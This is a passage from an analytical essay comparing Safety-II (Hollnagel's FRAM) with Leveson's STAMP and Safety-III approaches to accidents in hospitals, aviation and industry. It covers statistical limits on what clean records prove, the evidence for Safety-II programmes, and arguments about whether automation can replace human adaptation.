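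The hospital could reduce the harmful variability by keeping stronger bags in the pharmacy until the library lists them, or by having the pharmacist phone the ward about any change. It could support useful variability, such as the pharmacist's skill at finding substitutes. It could also order nurses to read every label, but the label would match the library 199 times in 200, and the habit might not last. A barcode link between bag and pump would make the comparison automatically, though people would adjust to that as well. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses*, a review of ways to reduce medication errors, cites a finding that nurses used at least one workaround in 62.7 percent of 5,793 observed drug administrations with barcode scanning.

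### Leveson's objections and STAMP

Leveson argues that FRAM still relies on linear causes, by which she means a sequence in which each event leads to the next. This is the sense used in accident research, and it differs from the mathematical one, in which a nonlinear effect is out of proportion to its cause. Coinciding adjustments may have a disproportionate effect, but in her view the events still form a sequence, and resonance only describes how one leads to the next.

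The overdose largely supports her view. The four adjustments caused it, and an engineer could draw them in a fault tree as four conditions that must all hold. But the engineer would first have to know about them, and someone looking only for failures might never write down "the second nurse reads the screen". FRAM contributes a way to find such conditions, and it doesn't require a new kind of causation.

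Leveson's second objection is that FRAM is a way of drawing a system, and that analysing the drawing is a separate job. She compares it to SADT, an engineering notation from the 1960s that uses rectangles instead of FRAM's hexagons. Hollnagel partly agrees, writing that FRAM "does not provide an analysis of what happens or could happen". But he also writes in the same guide that a FRAM model can explain how everyday adjustments lead to unexpected results. He maintains that the method has no built-in model of how systems work. Leveson replies that its four principles (equivalence, approximate adjustments, emergence and resonance) are such a model, and she seems plainly right.

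Leveson's alternative is STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which treats safety as a problem of control. A "controller" can be a person, a program or an organisation. It acts on a process, receives feedback, and relies on a "process model", its beliefs or stored data about the state of the process. Accidents happen when the controls don't keep the system out of hazardous states, often because the process model is wrong. In one of her examples, a spacecraft's software registered a landing too early and shut off the descent engines. She and Hollnagel agree that accidents can occur like this, without a failed component.

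Analysts use STPA, a method based on STAMP, to look for hazards in advance. They describe the system, map its control loops, identify control actions that could be unsafe, and work out the hazards that could follow. On the invented ward, they would ask how the pump's software gets the strength of the drug, and find that it uses a stored figure and receives no feedback from the bag. They would find this technical weakness faster with STPA than with FRAM, but the hospital would learn more from FRAM about why four sensible people let the mismatch through and what it would lose by forbidding their adjustments.

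STAMP has a clearer advantage in the 1984 disaster at Bhopal, India, where a chemical plant released methyl isocyanate and killed thousands of people. The plant had many protective devices, but the company, under pressure to cut costs, had halved the maintenance and operating staff and turned off the refrigeration that made the chemical less reactive. Two devices meant to neutralise or burn off escaping gas were out of operation for lack of maintenance. Auditors had noted the deficiencies two years earlier, but nobody corrected them. Leveson argues that even very adaptable operators could not have prevented the disaster. FRAM could include the cuts, since Hollnagel says that organisations adjust too, but calling them approximate adjustments would leave out the most important fact about them, that the company had a written warning.

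### The reply from FRAM's users

Hollnagel answers the charge that FRAM is linear by denying that the lines in its diagrams represent cause and effect. An input can start a function, but how well the function goes depends on its other aspects and on the surroundings. The model also has no fixed order, and analysts can use it to work through many different occasions. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a FRAM diagram shows a fixed chain of events, but the couplings are still causal. When a nurse programs a pump differently because time is short, the shortage of time is one of the causes.

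Leveson and Hollnagel both want to replace the single chain of failures as an explanation of accidents, but each accuses the other of linear thinking. Hollnagel and his colleagues list STAMP among the methods that reason backwards from consequences to causes. Leveson insists that STAMP isn't linear, because it allows for feedback loops and for one pressure that weakens many defences at once.

Leveson also wrote in 2020 that she could find no published FRAM study of a complex real system, but FRAM's users had published analyses of two airline crashes, Alaska Airlines flight 261 and Comair flight 5191, in 2007 and 2008. More recent work includes *FRAM Analysis of a Berthing Accident in a High-Throughput Brazilian Port*. In hospitals, researchers have used the method to study sepsis care, handovers and discharge, according to *Using Functional Resonance Analysis Methodology to identify potential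 safety improvements*. One of the studies it cites found that time pressure and interruptions led nurses to skip medication double-checks or do them superficially, much like the second nurse in the example. These studies show that people can apply FRAM to real work, but not that doing so made the work safer.

### The two methods on the same case

The only comparison here with a numerical score favours STPA. McCormack, Read and colleagues (2023), in *Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks*, had four analysts assess the same hypothetical task, each with a different method, then compared the risks each analyst listed with a benchmark list. STPA had the highest hit rate (the share of benchmark risks that the analyst found), the second-lowest rate of false alarms, and the best score on a measure that combines hits and errors. But only one analyst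 used each method, so the STPA analyst may have been better at the job. The benchmark was also a list of risks, which suits a method for finding hazards better than one for describing everyday work.

Demmer, Tecklenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of STPA and FRAM*, found neither method better overall. One author applied FRAM and another applied STPA to a published model of a community that shares a natural resource and pays for the infrastructure to reach it. They discussed their results only afterwards. The two analyses led to similar conclusions about the main problems, such as neglected infrastructure and overuse of the resource. Demmer and colleagues recommend using STPA first, to deal with foreseeable hazards, and then FRAM, to study how the system copes with disruptions nobody can prevent. They warn that different analysts may build different FRAM models of the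 same system, and that both methods are hard to validate.

They also summarise three earlier comparisons based on real accidents or incidents. For coal mines, researchers found the STAMP-based analysis more comprehensive but FRAM's diagrams easier to follow. A study of a refinery accident found that STAMP set out the hierarchy of control, while FRAM gave a broader view of the later effects. The third study concerned a submarine that flooded after a mechanical failure, killing everyone on board, and the researchers judged the methods complementary. All three compare what analysts wrote down, and none of the reported results shows which method's recommendations prevent more accidents.

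### A cracked part

The submarine raises the question of whether success and failure can still happen in "the same way" when a piece of equipment breaks. A metal bracket holds as long as it is strong enough for the load, and breaks if a crack weakens it too much. The bracket isn't adjusting to anything in either case. Leveson makes the same point about car brakes, which stop the car when they perform as designed and may fail to when they leak fluid.

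Hollnagel and colleagues concede much of this. They accept that describing a part as either working or failed is valid for technology, and that failures and malfunctions explain some adverse outcomes. The principle of equivalence therefore doesn't apply to the bracket breaking. The right response is the Safety-I one of finding the crack, replacing the bracket and inspecting others like it.

It may still help explain why the cracked bracket was in service. Alaska Airlines flight 261 crashed in 2000 after the worn threads of a nut in the tail's control mechanism gave way. The US National Transportation Safety Board attributed the wear to insufficient lubrication. It also criticised the airline's longer intervals between lubrications and between wear checks, which the regulator had approved. Airlines often lengthen maintenance intervals without harm, so these changes resemble the everyday trade-offs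 that Hollnagel describes. But the metal had a physical limit, and a mechanic could measure how much of the thread was left. If a part breaks because of a manufacturing flaw that no inspection could have found, a study of everyday adjustments can explain even less.

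## Does more going right mean more safety?

Safety-II defines a system as safe when as many things as possible go right, but critics question whether a count of successes measures safety. The nut in flight 261's tail, for example, wore down over many flights that ended safely, so the aircraft became more dangerous as its successful flights added up. Leveson has pressed this question hardest. She begins by arguing that Hollnagel describes Safety-I, the older view, so badly that almost any alternative would look good by comparison.

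### Whether anyone practises Safety-I

Leveson writes that in 40 years of safety engineering she has not come across the approach Hollnagel calls Safety-I, except perhaps in a few unsophisticated organisations. She calls it a straw man. For example, Hollnagel writes that accident analysis and risk assessment imply a belief that designers can foresee everything that might go wrong. Leveson replies that an engineer who believed this would put the risk at zero and have nothing to assess.

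She also rejects the claim that safety work is mainly reactive. After the Second World War, American defence engineers began looking for hazards during design, partly because changing finished equipment had become expensive. NASA adopted their methods after a fire killed three Apollo astronauts in 1967. These engineers had been trying to anticipate events for decades before Hollnagel credited Safety-II with doing so in his table.

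Her case is weaker in the fields where Safety-II has most of its followers. She grants that workplace safety, which tries to prevent injuries to employees, comes closest to Hollnagel's description, and that health care has put much of its effort into investigating harm after the fact. Provan, Woods and colleagues (2020), in *Safety II professionals*, cite a survey of 5,495 safety professionals in 12 countries. In every country, more than 60 percent checked compliance with procedures, investigated accidents and audited people's behaviour at work. That work sounds much like Safety-I, although the list also includes workplace risk assessment, which isn't reactive.

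One row of Leveson's own table also supports Hollnagel. She adds a column to his comparison for current safety engineering, and in the row on accidents she writes that engineers explain them by linear chains of failure events and look for a root cause. Hollnagel attributes almost the same belief to Safety-I. It is therefore fair to call his description of Safety-I as a whole a straw man, particularly if it is meant to include aircraft designers, but some of it is accurate.

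The white papers call the two views complementary and expect most existing practices to continue, so defenders can answer that none of this matters much. Leveson finds this puzzling because, in her view, Hollnagel spends 200 pages attacking successful methods and then recommends that everyone keep using them. He also contradicts that recommendation in a 2018 book, where he writes that efforts to prevent things from going wrong "should therefore be replaced" by efforts to make everything go well. Leveson calls this incredibly dangerous. A hospital that took it literally would stop working to prevent operations on the wrong leg. The white papers' version is much more sensible, but it makes Safety-II an addition to safety engineering and gives up the claim to have overturned it. *Debates and politics in safety science* (Haavik, 2021) also makes Safety-II look less like a break with the past,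 because it traces resilience engineering back to Jens Rasmussen and James Reason, two leading figures in the older research on human error.

### What counts as going right

Leveson's more serious objection is that "goes right" has no definition. For a flight, it could mean landing on time, pleasing the passengers, or not crashing. The airline's chief executive may be content with late flights if they save fuel, while the passengers are not.

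She tests the phrase on Hollnagel's statement that it is more important for things to go right than for things not to go wrong. If "going right" means having no accident, the statement becomes the empty claim that it is more important not to have an accident than not to have an accident. If it means that a chemical plant produces its daily quota, the statement is alarming, because meeting the quota would then matter more than keeping toxic chemicals out of the neighbourhood.

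Engineers avoid the problem by separating goals from constraints. The plant's goal might be to make a certain amount of ethylene a day. Its constraints are that it must not explode, pollute its surroundings, or kill or seriously injure its workers. A plant can meet its goal and break a constraint on the same day. In another of Leveson's examples, a factory raises its output and gives its workers repetitive stress injuries, so a rise in output isn't evidence that injuries have fallen. She doesn't think safety and productivity usually conflict, except in the short term, since accidents are bad for production too.

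Counting successes can mislead even on a ward where more right doses mean fewer wrong ones, because the count gives every outcome the same weight. Suppose two wards each give 10,000 doses. On the first, ten patients get a vitamin tablet an hour late. On the second, one patient gets ten times the prescribed morphine and dies. The second ward has 9,999 successes to the first ward's 9,990, so it is safer by Hollnagel's definition. Anyone who wants to avoid that conclusion has to say which outcomes matter and how much, and that means starting from the losses.

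Provan and colleagues offer a better definition. They call safety the ability of a system to perform its intended purpose "whilst preventing harm to persons". The group includes David Woods and Sidney Dekker, two of the best-known researchers in resilience engineering, so the correction comes from within the field. Under this definition, the factory no longer counts as safe if it injures its workers, however much it makes. But the definition doesn't fully cover the chemical plant, which could poison a river without hurting any person. Leveson's definition also includes damage to the environment and to property.

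Once the definition of safety includes harm again, Safety-I and Safety-II differ in method. Provan and colleagues call the two methods "centralized control", in which an organisation decides centrally what is safe and gets people to work accordingly, and "guided adaptability", in which it helps people adapt safely to situations that nobody planned for. Cooper (2020), a safety consultant and critic of Safety-II, makes a similar point in *The Emperor has no clothes*, objecting that "the ability to succeed" describes a means of reaching a goal but not the goal itself. It seems best to drop the redefinition of safety and keep the claim about method, which never depended on it.

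### Reliable but unsafe, safe but unreliable

The redefinition also blurs the distinction between safety and reliability. Leveson's example of a reliable but unsafe system is an Airbus A320 that landed at Warsaw in a heavy rainstorm. Pilots normally reverse engine thrust to slow an aircraft after landing. Doing that in the air is dangerous, so the software blocked it until it detected certain signs that the aircraft was on the ground. In the unusual conditions that day, those signs were missing, so the software treated the aircraft as airborne and blocked the pilots' command. The aircraft hit a mound beyond the end of the runway. The software had done exactly what its designers specified, so a more reliable version would also have blocked the command.

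The opposite case is a railway signal that turns red whenever its circuit breaks. If the wiring is bad and the circuit breaks every week, the signal is unreliable and the trains run late. But each failure stops a train, and a stopped train is usually safe. (Aircraft designers can't use the same trick, since an aircraft can't stop in the air.)

A defender of Safety-II can answer the Warsaw case reasonably well. Hollnagel's fuller definition of safety is the ability to succeed under varying conditions, and the software succeeded only under the conditions its designers had expected. The signal is harder to reconcile with Safety-II. Every late train counts as something that didn't go right, so under this definition the bad wiring makes the railway less safe even though it endangers nobody. A manager who wanted as many trains as possible to arrive on time would do better with a signal that failed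 to green.

Safety also depends on a component's surroundings, so a record of success in one system does not show that the component will be safe in another. Leveson describes a navigation unit that worked safely on the Ariane 4 rocket. Engineers reused it on the Ariane 5, which flew a different trajectory, and it contributed to the loss of the rocket on its first launch.

### Safety-III

Leveson calls her alternative Safety-III, although she says that most of it dates from American defence work in the 1950s. A system's stakeholders first list the losses they consider unacceptable, such as deaths, injuries, environmental damage and lost equipment. Engineers then look for hazards that could lead to those losses and deal with each in a fixed order of preference. They first try to eliminate the hazard. If that is impossible or would defeat the system's purpose, they try to make the hazard rarer,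 then to stop it from leading to an accident, and finally to limit the damage.

Suppose a plant becomes dangerous if someone leaves a valve open after maintenance. Engineers might redesign the pipework so that an open valve does no harm. Failing that, they could add an interlock that prevents the plant from restarting until the valve is closed, or a tank to catch whatever escapes. Their last choice would be an evacuation alarm.

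Safety-III attributes accidents to inadequate control of hazards, as STAMP does, and Leveson denies that any accident has a single root cause. She agrees with Hollnagel that people need to be flexible when something unexpected happens. But she objects that he looks for resilience almost entirely in operators, when it depends on the whole system. Designers should design systems so that variation in people's work stays safe, and losses are still avoided when a person, a program or a manager goes beyond the safe limits.

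This is a clearer account of safety than Hollnagel's, and it gives the right answers about the factory, the signal and the two wards. But engineers can only control hazards that somebody has thought of. After an accident, an investigator can always describe some control as inadequate, much as almost any behaviour fits Hollnagel's trade-off between efficiency and thoroughness. The evidence for the account is also largely indirect. Leveson cites commercial aviation as one of the industries most successful at preventing accidents, but airlines and manufacturers also rely on regulation, incident reporting, training and accident investigation, so their record can't show how much any one of these contributes.

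Hollnagel argues that people must understand how a job normally goes before they can recognise that something is wrong with it. Leveson replies that she can identify the open valve as a hazard without knowing how the rest of the maintenance is done. She is right about that, but choosing a remedy does require knowing how the work is done. If the fitters leave the valve open because they need it open to test a pump, a rule that they always close it will fail, and they may find a way round an interlock. Somebody has to watch the job, or ask the people who do it, to learn why they leave the valve open.

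In *A risk science perspective* (2022), the Norwegian risk researcher Terje Aven finds that the literature on the three approaches deals with risk only to a limited extent. He argues that people need the concepts and methods of risk analysis to understand the approaches, decide which one suits a given system, and apply it.

Leveson writes that a system has behaved safely if no losses have occurred, and she leaves predictions about the future to the concept of risk. By that definition, flight 261's aircraft behaved safely until the day it crashed. The definition is consistent, but an airline deciding whether to keep an aircraft in service needs to know about the next flight. A count of successes has the same limitation. In an earlier paper, which AHRQ PSNet's *What is safety science* (2013) summarises, Aven argued that safety science needs broader ways of treating uncertainty. One reason is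 that you can't tell from a probability alone whether it is based on ten million flights or a guess.

### What a clean record can show

Statistics can put a limit on what a record without failures proves. If an activity fails with the same probability *p* each time, independently of the other times, the chance of *n* runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, as it was for the saw cuts. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians usually look for the value of *p* at which such a record would turn up only 5 percent of the time:

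(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If no failures occur in n trials, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three. A ward that gives 10,000 doses without a mistake can rule out, with 95 percent confidence, an error rate above 3 in 10,000. It can't rule out a lower rate, such as the 1 in 10,000 in Hollnagel's usual example.

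| To show that the failure rate is below | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million |

At the 2012 level of traffic, the world's airlines could in principle collect 30 million clean flights in under ten months. A single airline with 1,000 flights a day would need 82 years. By then it would have replaced all its aircraft and staff, so it could not reasonably assume a constant failure rate. The same problem arises on a smaller scale whenever a hospital changes its pumps or its rota. Failures may also cluster on particular nights or under particular managers, which would make 10,000 doses from one ward weaker evidence than the formula implies.

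This arithmetic is equally awkward for a Safety-I manager who celebrates a year without accidents and a Safety-II manager who celebrates a year of successes, because both are looking at the same record. The Safety-II manager will also find improvement harder to see. If a ward halves its mistake rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000, its success rate rises only from 99.99 percent to 99.995 percent.

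### Studying success without counting it

Hollnagel's best reply is that he wants people to study how success comes about rather than count successes. On this view, the weakness of clean records as evidence of safety supports Safety-II, because if 10,000 good outcomes reveal so little about the danger, managers should look at the work that produced them.

Suppose nurses on a ward prepare a wrong dose once in 100 times, and a second nurse catches 99 of every 100 mistakes. One wrong dose in 10,000 then reaches a patient. Someone who watches the preparation of 10,000 doses sees about 100 mistakes and learns how the second nurse catches them, while looking only at outcomes would show one bad event.

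Suppose that a new rota doubles the rate of mistakes to 2 in 100, and that the number of patients who get a wrong dose doubles too. By the usual statistical standards (an 80 percent chance of detecting the change, tested at the 5 percent level), an observer would need to watch about 2,300 preparations before the new rota and 2,300 after it to detect the extra mistakes. To detect the extra wrong doses reaching patients, the hospital would need data on about 235,000 doses before and 235,000 after, and the rota might change again before it had collected that much.

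That is a large advantage, but not all of it is unique to Safety-II, because organisations that report near misses also count mistakes that somebody caught. Observers of ordinary work can add an explanation of why the second nurse catches these mistakes and what would make catching them harder.

Studying the work doesn't get around the rule of three either. To show that the second nurse misses fewer than 1 mistake in 100, the ward would need to see the nurse catch 300 in a row. With one mistake in every 100 preparations, that would take 30,000 preparations, the same number of clean doses needed to show the same thing directly. A simulator could supply the mistakes faster, but multiplying the two nurses' rates also assumes that their errors are independent, an assumption Hollnagel criticises in fault trees. Close study of successful work can reveal a weakness or warn of a change long before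 the accident figures do, but it can't prove that the accident rate is very low.

Leveson goes further, arguing that operators can't know whether an action is safe until an accident or near miss occurs, since the other conditions for an accident may simply not have arisen yet. This is too pessimistic. Anyone watching the saw operator in Heinrich's case could see, without waiting through 1,500 cuts, that nothing stood between the blade and the operator's thumb. But the observer does need to know that losing a thumb is the danger to look for. Cooper similarly writes that a focus on what goes right presupposes an understanding of what goes wrong. So there is a practical reason for the white papers' advice to combine the two views. Without a list of possible losses, a person studying successful work can't tell which parts of it matter for safety.

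### Whether Safety-II programmes reduce harm

Cooper groups Safety-II with two related movements, Human and Organizational Performance and Safety Differently. He concludes that no published, peer-reviewed evidence supports their claims and that nobody knows whether they improve safety or reduce injuries. He complains that regulators in Australia, Britain, the Netherlands and New Zealand took up the ideas anyway. In health care, according to Leistikow and Bal's *Resilience and regulation, an odd couple* (2020), Dutch hospital, professional and patient federations made Safety-II one of three pillars of their national patient safety strategy, and the English health service adopted its principles in 2019. Cooper calls his article a position paper, and it is not a systematic review, but later work has done little to overturn his conclusion. A few evaluations report fewer harms after a programme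 that included learning from success, but none can show that this part was responsible.

The most thorough search is by Birkeli, Lindahl and colleagues (2025), in *Strategies and tools to learn from work that goes well within healthcare*. They screened 5,298 records published up to February 2023 and included 22 articles, which described 16 tools. Five of the articles contained no empirical research. Most of the others relied on staff surveys and interviews, and few examined patient outcomes. They left out studies of FRAM because other reviews had covered them.

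The tool with the most research behind it is Learning from Excellence, in which staff report a colleague's good work much as they would report an incident. In one British children's intensive care unit, 93 percent of the staff who answered a survey agreed that such reports can improve morale, and 87 percent that they can improve the quality of care. These answers show that staff liked the idea. In a later study, prescribers received reports when they met a high standard, and the use of antibiotics fell by 6.5 percent. That result is objective and probably welcome, but it doesn't show that fewer patients were harmed.

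The most striking result comes from an acute medical unit in Britain, where a team chose a "save of the month", worked out why the care had succeeded, and tried to make that happen more often. Cardiac arrests fell by more than half. Birkeli and colleagues give the rates as 4.3 per 100 before and 1.1 per 1,000 after, which looks like a misprint in one of the denominators. If both rates are per 1,000, the fall was about 74 percent. The unit also discussed improvements in daily safety briefings and tested them as it went along, so we can't tell how much of the fall came from learning from success and how much from ordinary quality improvement. The study dates from 2017, before Cooper's article, so his "no evidence" was a little too strong if this counts as Safety-II.

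The results of an English care home programme are also hard to attribute to any one method. *The Effect of Providing Staff Training and Enhanced Support to Care Homes* reports significantly fewer falls, urinary infections and severe pressure ulcers after the programme, although milder ulcers and hospital admissions rose slightly. The homes had adopted Learning from Excellence alongside risk-monitoring tools and short cycles of testing changes, and any of these may have helped.

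Daily meetings about ordinary work have had less obvious effects. *Experience of learning from everyday work in daily safety huddles* evaluates a practice at a Swedish children's hospital, where staff spent five to ten minutes in the afternoon discussing how they had succeeded that day. Most measures of the unit's safety culture did not change, and the staff found it hard to talk about work that had gone well. Birkeli and colleagues add that too few people answered the survey to establish reliably whether the meetings had an effect.

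Two Dutch projects published since the review made progress with this kind of work but did not examine whether it reduced harm. In *A Safety-II approach to learn from practice variation in the diagnostic process*, Roos, Zwaan and colleagues (2025) followed 40 patients through a large emergency department. They looked for differences in how doctors and nurses worked, then met with staff to decide which practices to spread. In one round, the two patients who got through fastest were the ones who had blood taken on arrival, so the department made that standard practice. It introduced five changes in all, and staff followed them in 67 to 100 percent of the cases observed afterwards. The researchers did not test whether diagnoses became more accurate.

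The other project came closest to a proper test. Researchers planned to use FRAM in hospital wards to compare written procedures with the work as staff did it, and the Dutch trial register Onderzoek met Mensen lists 19 hospitals for the study. They chose a stepped-wedge design, in which every ward eventually gets the programme, in random order, and the wards still waiting serve as a comparison. The pandemic disrupted this plan. *Enhancing team process improvement* (van Dijk, van Eikenhorst and Wagner, 2026) describes what remained of the part on checking patients' medicines at discharge. Nine wards in eight hospitals joined when they had time, and the researchers gave up measuring the effect on safety.

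They did learn something about the work. On three wards, for instance, nurses didn't always feel able to explain complicated medicines to patients going home and would call the pharmacy at the last minute. Eight of the nine wards proposed improvements, but only three had put one into practice, and only one had written an action plan.

These studies were so small that harm would have been difficult to measure anyway. *Can using the functional resonance analysis method*, the protocol for the abandoned trial, describes a more conventional Dutch safety programme that ran from 2008 to 2012. The share of patients who had a preventable adverse event, an injury that better care would have avoided, fell from 2.3 to 1.6 percent. To detect a fall of that size reliably, researchers would need about 6,100 patients before a programme and 6,100 after it, and more if the patients came from only a few hospitals.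 At a rate of 2.3 percent, about one of the 40 patients in the emergency department would have had a preventable adverse event.

Conventional safety work doesn't have an impressive record either. Provan and colleagues find no compelling evidence that safety professionals improve safety in their organisations, and Carson-Stevens, Donaldson and Sheikh (2018), in *The Rise of Patient Safety-II*, write that relatively few evaluations of patient safety work show convincing reductions in harm. *Learning does not just happen* notes that adverse events still affect 5 to 10 percent of hospital patients despite two decades of effort, and suggests that Safety-I methods may be inadequate. That inference is shaky, because hospitals may be treating sicker patients or getting better at finding harm, and the Dutch figures did fall. Even if Safety-I had failed completely, that wouldn't show that Safety-II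 works.

Evaluations of conventional programmes more often count injuries, but they have their own flaws. *Use of Safety Stand-Down Initiatives to Reduce Hospital Harm Events* describes a hospital that called staff together to focus on one kind of harm whenever its numbers looked unusually bad. Afterwards, one type of bloodstream infection decreased by 78.9 percent and patient falls by 20.4 percent. But an unusually bad month is usually followed by a better one, so some of the reduction would probably have happened anyway.

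A direct test would be harder still for airlines. NASA's studies of pilots and controllers describe how they adapt, but don't test whether a programme that encourages adaptation makes flying safer. At the 2012 rate of one accident in 500,000 flights, researchers would need about 23.5 million flights before a programme and 23.5 million after it to detect even a halving of accidents. An airline would have to judge the programme by something much more common, such as unstabilized approaches, and show that reducing them reduces accidents.

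## The argument that automation cannot remove the need for human adaptation

Evidence that Safety-II programmes reduce harm is thin, but the main Safety-II argument about automation doesn't depend on it. If people keep complex work going by adjusting to conditions nobody foresaw, then an organisation that replaces those people with machines has to get the adjusting done some other way. The argument is that it can't:

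1. Automation works only in conditions that its designers specified.
2. Nobody can fully specify the conditions of real work.
3. Something has to absorb the difference between the specified conditions and the real ones.
4. Only people can absorb it.

Therefore people remain necessary, however good the machines become.

Hollnagel and colleagues state the first three premises in nearly these words. They write that technology can run by itself as long as its environment is "completely specified" and nothing varies unexpectedly. Nobody can create such conditions in a sociotechnical system, they argue, so "humans (and organisations)" must act as a buffer. Including organisations matters because they can do this far from the machine, and long before or after anything goes wrong.

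### The tasks left over

For the fourth premise they quote *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper by the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge about the control of industrial plants. Bainbridge observed that designers may see the operator as unreliable and inefficient, and so try to automate the operator's job. But designers can automate only what they understand well enough to specify. The operator is left with "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate", an arbitrary collection for which the designer may have provided little support. The operator also has to watch the automation and, when it goes wrong, take over or call someone more experienced.

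Written procedures don't cover every situation either, so Bainbridge finds it ironic that companies train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to think for themselves.

Bainbridge observed that operators are left with the tasks a designer can't think how to automate. This describes well how plants come to be automated, but it is weak evidence that only people can adapt when conditions differ from the design, because those tasks depend on the designer and the year. Bainbridge was aware of this, and after noting that efforts to aid people's limited capacity had pushed computers to the limit of theirs, she added that technology "has a way of catching up with such remarks".

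She also gives reasons for keeping people in a system that are unrelated to the limits of machines. Automating a task may cost more than the product is worth, and the public may refuse to accept a dangerous system with nobody in it. Community of Metros, an international benchmarking group, reports that some metro lines have an attendant on every train for reasons other than operating it, even though the trains can run with no staff aboard. So the presence of staff on an automated system doesn't prove that the automation needs them.

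### A machine as a set of rules

Hollnagel and Dekker give the first premise a more exact form. They describe a machine or program as a finite automaton, which has a set of inputs, a set of outputs, a set of internal states, and two sets of rules:

next state = λ(present state, input)

output = δ(present state, input)

A very simple infusion pump might have these rules:

| Present state | Input | Next state | Output |
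|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | A number, then Start | Running | The drug flows at that rate |
| Running | Stop | Stopped | The flow ends |
| Running | Air in the line | Stopped | An alarm sounds |

Suppose a nurse presses Start without entering a number. No rule covers this input, so it is undefined, and the pump either does nothing or goes to some default state. Now suppose the nurse types 10, meaning 10 millilitres an hour, but the pump works in milligrams an hour. The first rule applies and the pump starts. If the bag contains 2 mg per millilitre, the patient gets 5 millilitres an hour, half of what the nurse intended. Hollnagel and Dekker would call this a misread input, and they warn that it can put a machine into a state nobody anticipated.

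Designers can fully handle the undefined input by adding a rule for "anything else" that keeps the pump stopped and makes it beep. They can't do the same for the misread input, because 10 is a valid number. Designers can write a rule for every input a machine can receive, but they can't foresee every situation that could produce a given input. At Warsaw, the software that blocked the pilots' reverse thrust also received valid signals, which on almost any other day would have meant that the aircraft was in the air.

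Leveson objects that the model fits computers and not machines in general. She is right, but the objection matters little because computers run most automation. She also rejects the claim, which Hollnagel and Dekker repeat, that designers end up treating users as automatons too, because users must choose from the inputs the machine accepts. In her experience, engineers expect people to behave differently from machines and often count on them to step in when the hardware or software fails. The claim has some truth for systems such as telephone menus, but it does little to explain why engineers put people in control rooms.

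A bigger problem for the first premise is that many machines cope with conditions nobody listed. A thermostat switches the heating on when the room is too cold, whether the cause is a snowstorm or an open window. Engineers call this feedback control. Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, gives the example of an automatic pilot so good that the passengers can't tell whether it is gusty outside. Leveson remarks that Hollnagel's "approximate adjustments" sound much like feedback control, which would mean machines have long been making them.

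The thermostat still can't keep the room warm if the heater is too weak for the weather, or if someone hangs a wet coat over the sensor. A fairer version of the first premise is that automation works within the range of conditions its designers built it for, as long as its inputs mean what they assumed. This is weaker than "completely specified", but it is enough for the argument, because real conditions sometimes fall outside that range.

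### If the designer can't foresee it, can the operator handle it?

Leveson also disputes the second premise. She writes that an aircraft doesn't change faster than engineers can describe it, and that flying in one would be unsafe if nobody knew why it stayed in the air. Even emergency management, which Hollnagel calls intractable, relies on supplies, communication channels and trained workers arranged in advance.

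Leveson is right about the aircraft as a machine, but the premise concerns the conditions in which people use it, including the weather, other traffic, and a maintenance crew working late. She accepts that engineers can't foresee all of these, so she and Hollnagel disagree less here than the tone of her paper suggests.

Her better objection is to then relying on the operator. If the engineers who designed a system can't understand it, an operator has little chance of understanding it and reacting correctly while something is going wrong.

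The operator's one real advantage is being present, and so not having to guess at every case in advance as a designer does. A nurse who reads the label on an unusually strong bag doesn't need to have foreseen the shortage that led the pharmacist to send it. But this advantage disappears when the important fact is hidden. Hollnagel and Dekker discuss the two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in which software pushed the nose of the aircraft down. The manufacturer had insisted that pilots of earlier 737s needed no extra training, and neither the pilots nor the airlines knew the software existed. Hollnagel and Dekker think the pilots had little chance, even though they were present and able to adapt.

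### Why replacing a person changes the remaining work

The substitution principle is the common assumption that a new machine has only its intended effects, so an organisation can replace a person with it and change nothing else. Hollnagel and Dekker argue that this works only when the parts of a system don't interact and don't wear appreciably. Changing a light bulb comes close to meeting these conditions, but replacing a train driver doesn't, because other people's work depends on what the driver does, including tasks that are in no job description.

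Researchers looked for such tasks on the Helsinki metro when the city was planning to run it by computer and monitor it from a control room. *Hidden roles of the train driver* reports three related studies of what the drivers contributed, and concludes that the job involves much more than operating the train and its doors. *Unraveling Metro Train Driver's Work*, a companion study based on 12 interviews and 4 field observations, reports that drivers also watch their surroundings and help different parts of the metro communicate. The samples were small and the metro organisation chose the participants, but a few drivers can be enough to identify a task that the plans left out.

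A more recent railway report, Europe's Rail's *ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report* (2026), examines the change from manual driving to trains that drive themselves with a driver still in the cab. A desk study of Swedish railways found that drivers become monitors and are more exposed to boredom, fatigue and loss of skill. In a Dutch simulation, the workload of traffic and network controllers went up because information from the automatic trains didn't match the controllers' existing systems and procedures. Better software might fix this mismatch, but until then automating the driver's work gives the controllers more to do.

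Removing the driver from the cab creates a new job, which Naumann and Thomas-Friedrich, in *Automation in Railway*, call the remote train operator. On a metro with no staff aboard, either control-centre staff or the system itself deals with emergencies, according to Intelligent Transport's *Automated Metros*.

Bainbridge adds that automation can make the hard parts of a job harder by taking away the easy parts. All this is good evidence that planners overlook work when they automate, but it doesn't show that machines can't do that work. Once researchers have listed the driver's hidden tasks, engineers can use the list as a specification and assign some tasks to cameras and intercoms and others to platform staff.

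### The law of requisite variety

Ashby's law of requisite variety gives the third premise some mathematical support. Ashby introduces the law with a game between two players, the disturbance and the regulator. The disturbance picks a row of the table below. The regulator sees the choice and picks a column. The regulator wins if the letter where the row and column meet is *a*.

| | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
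| 1 | b | a | c |
| 2 | a | c | b |
| 3 | c | b | a |

With all three columns available, the regulator can always win by answering row 1 with β, row 2 with α and row 3 with γ. With only α, the three rows lead to three different outcomes, and the regulator wins only on row 2. With α and β, it can win on rows 1 and 2 but not on row 3.

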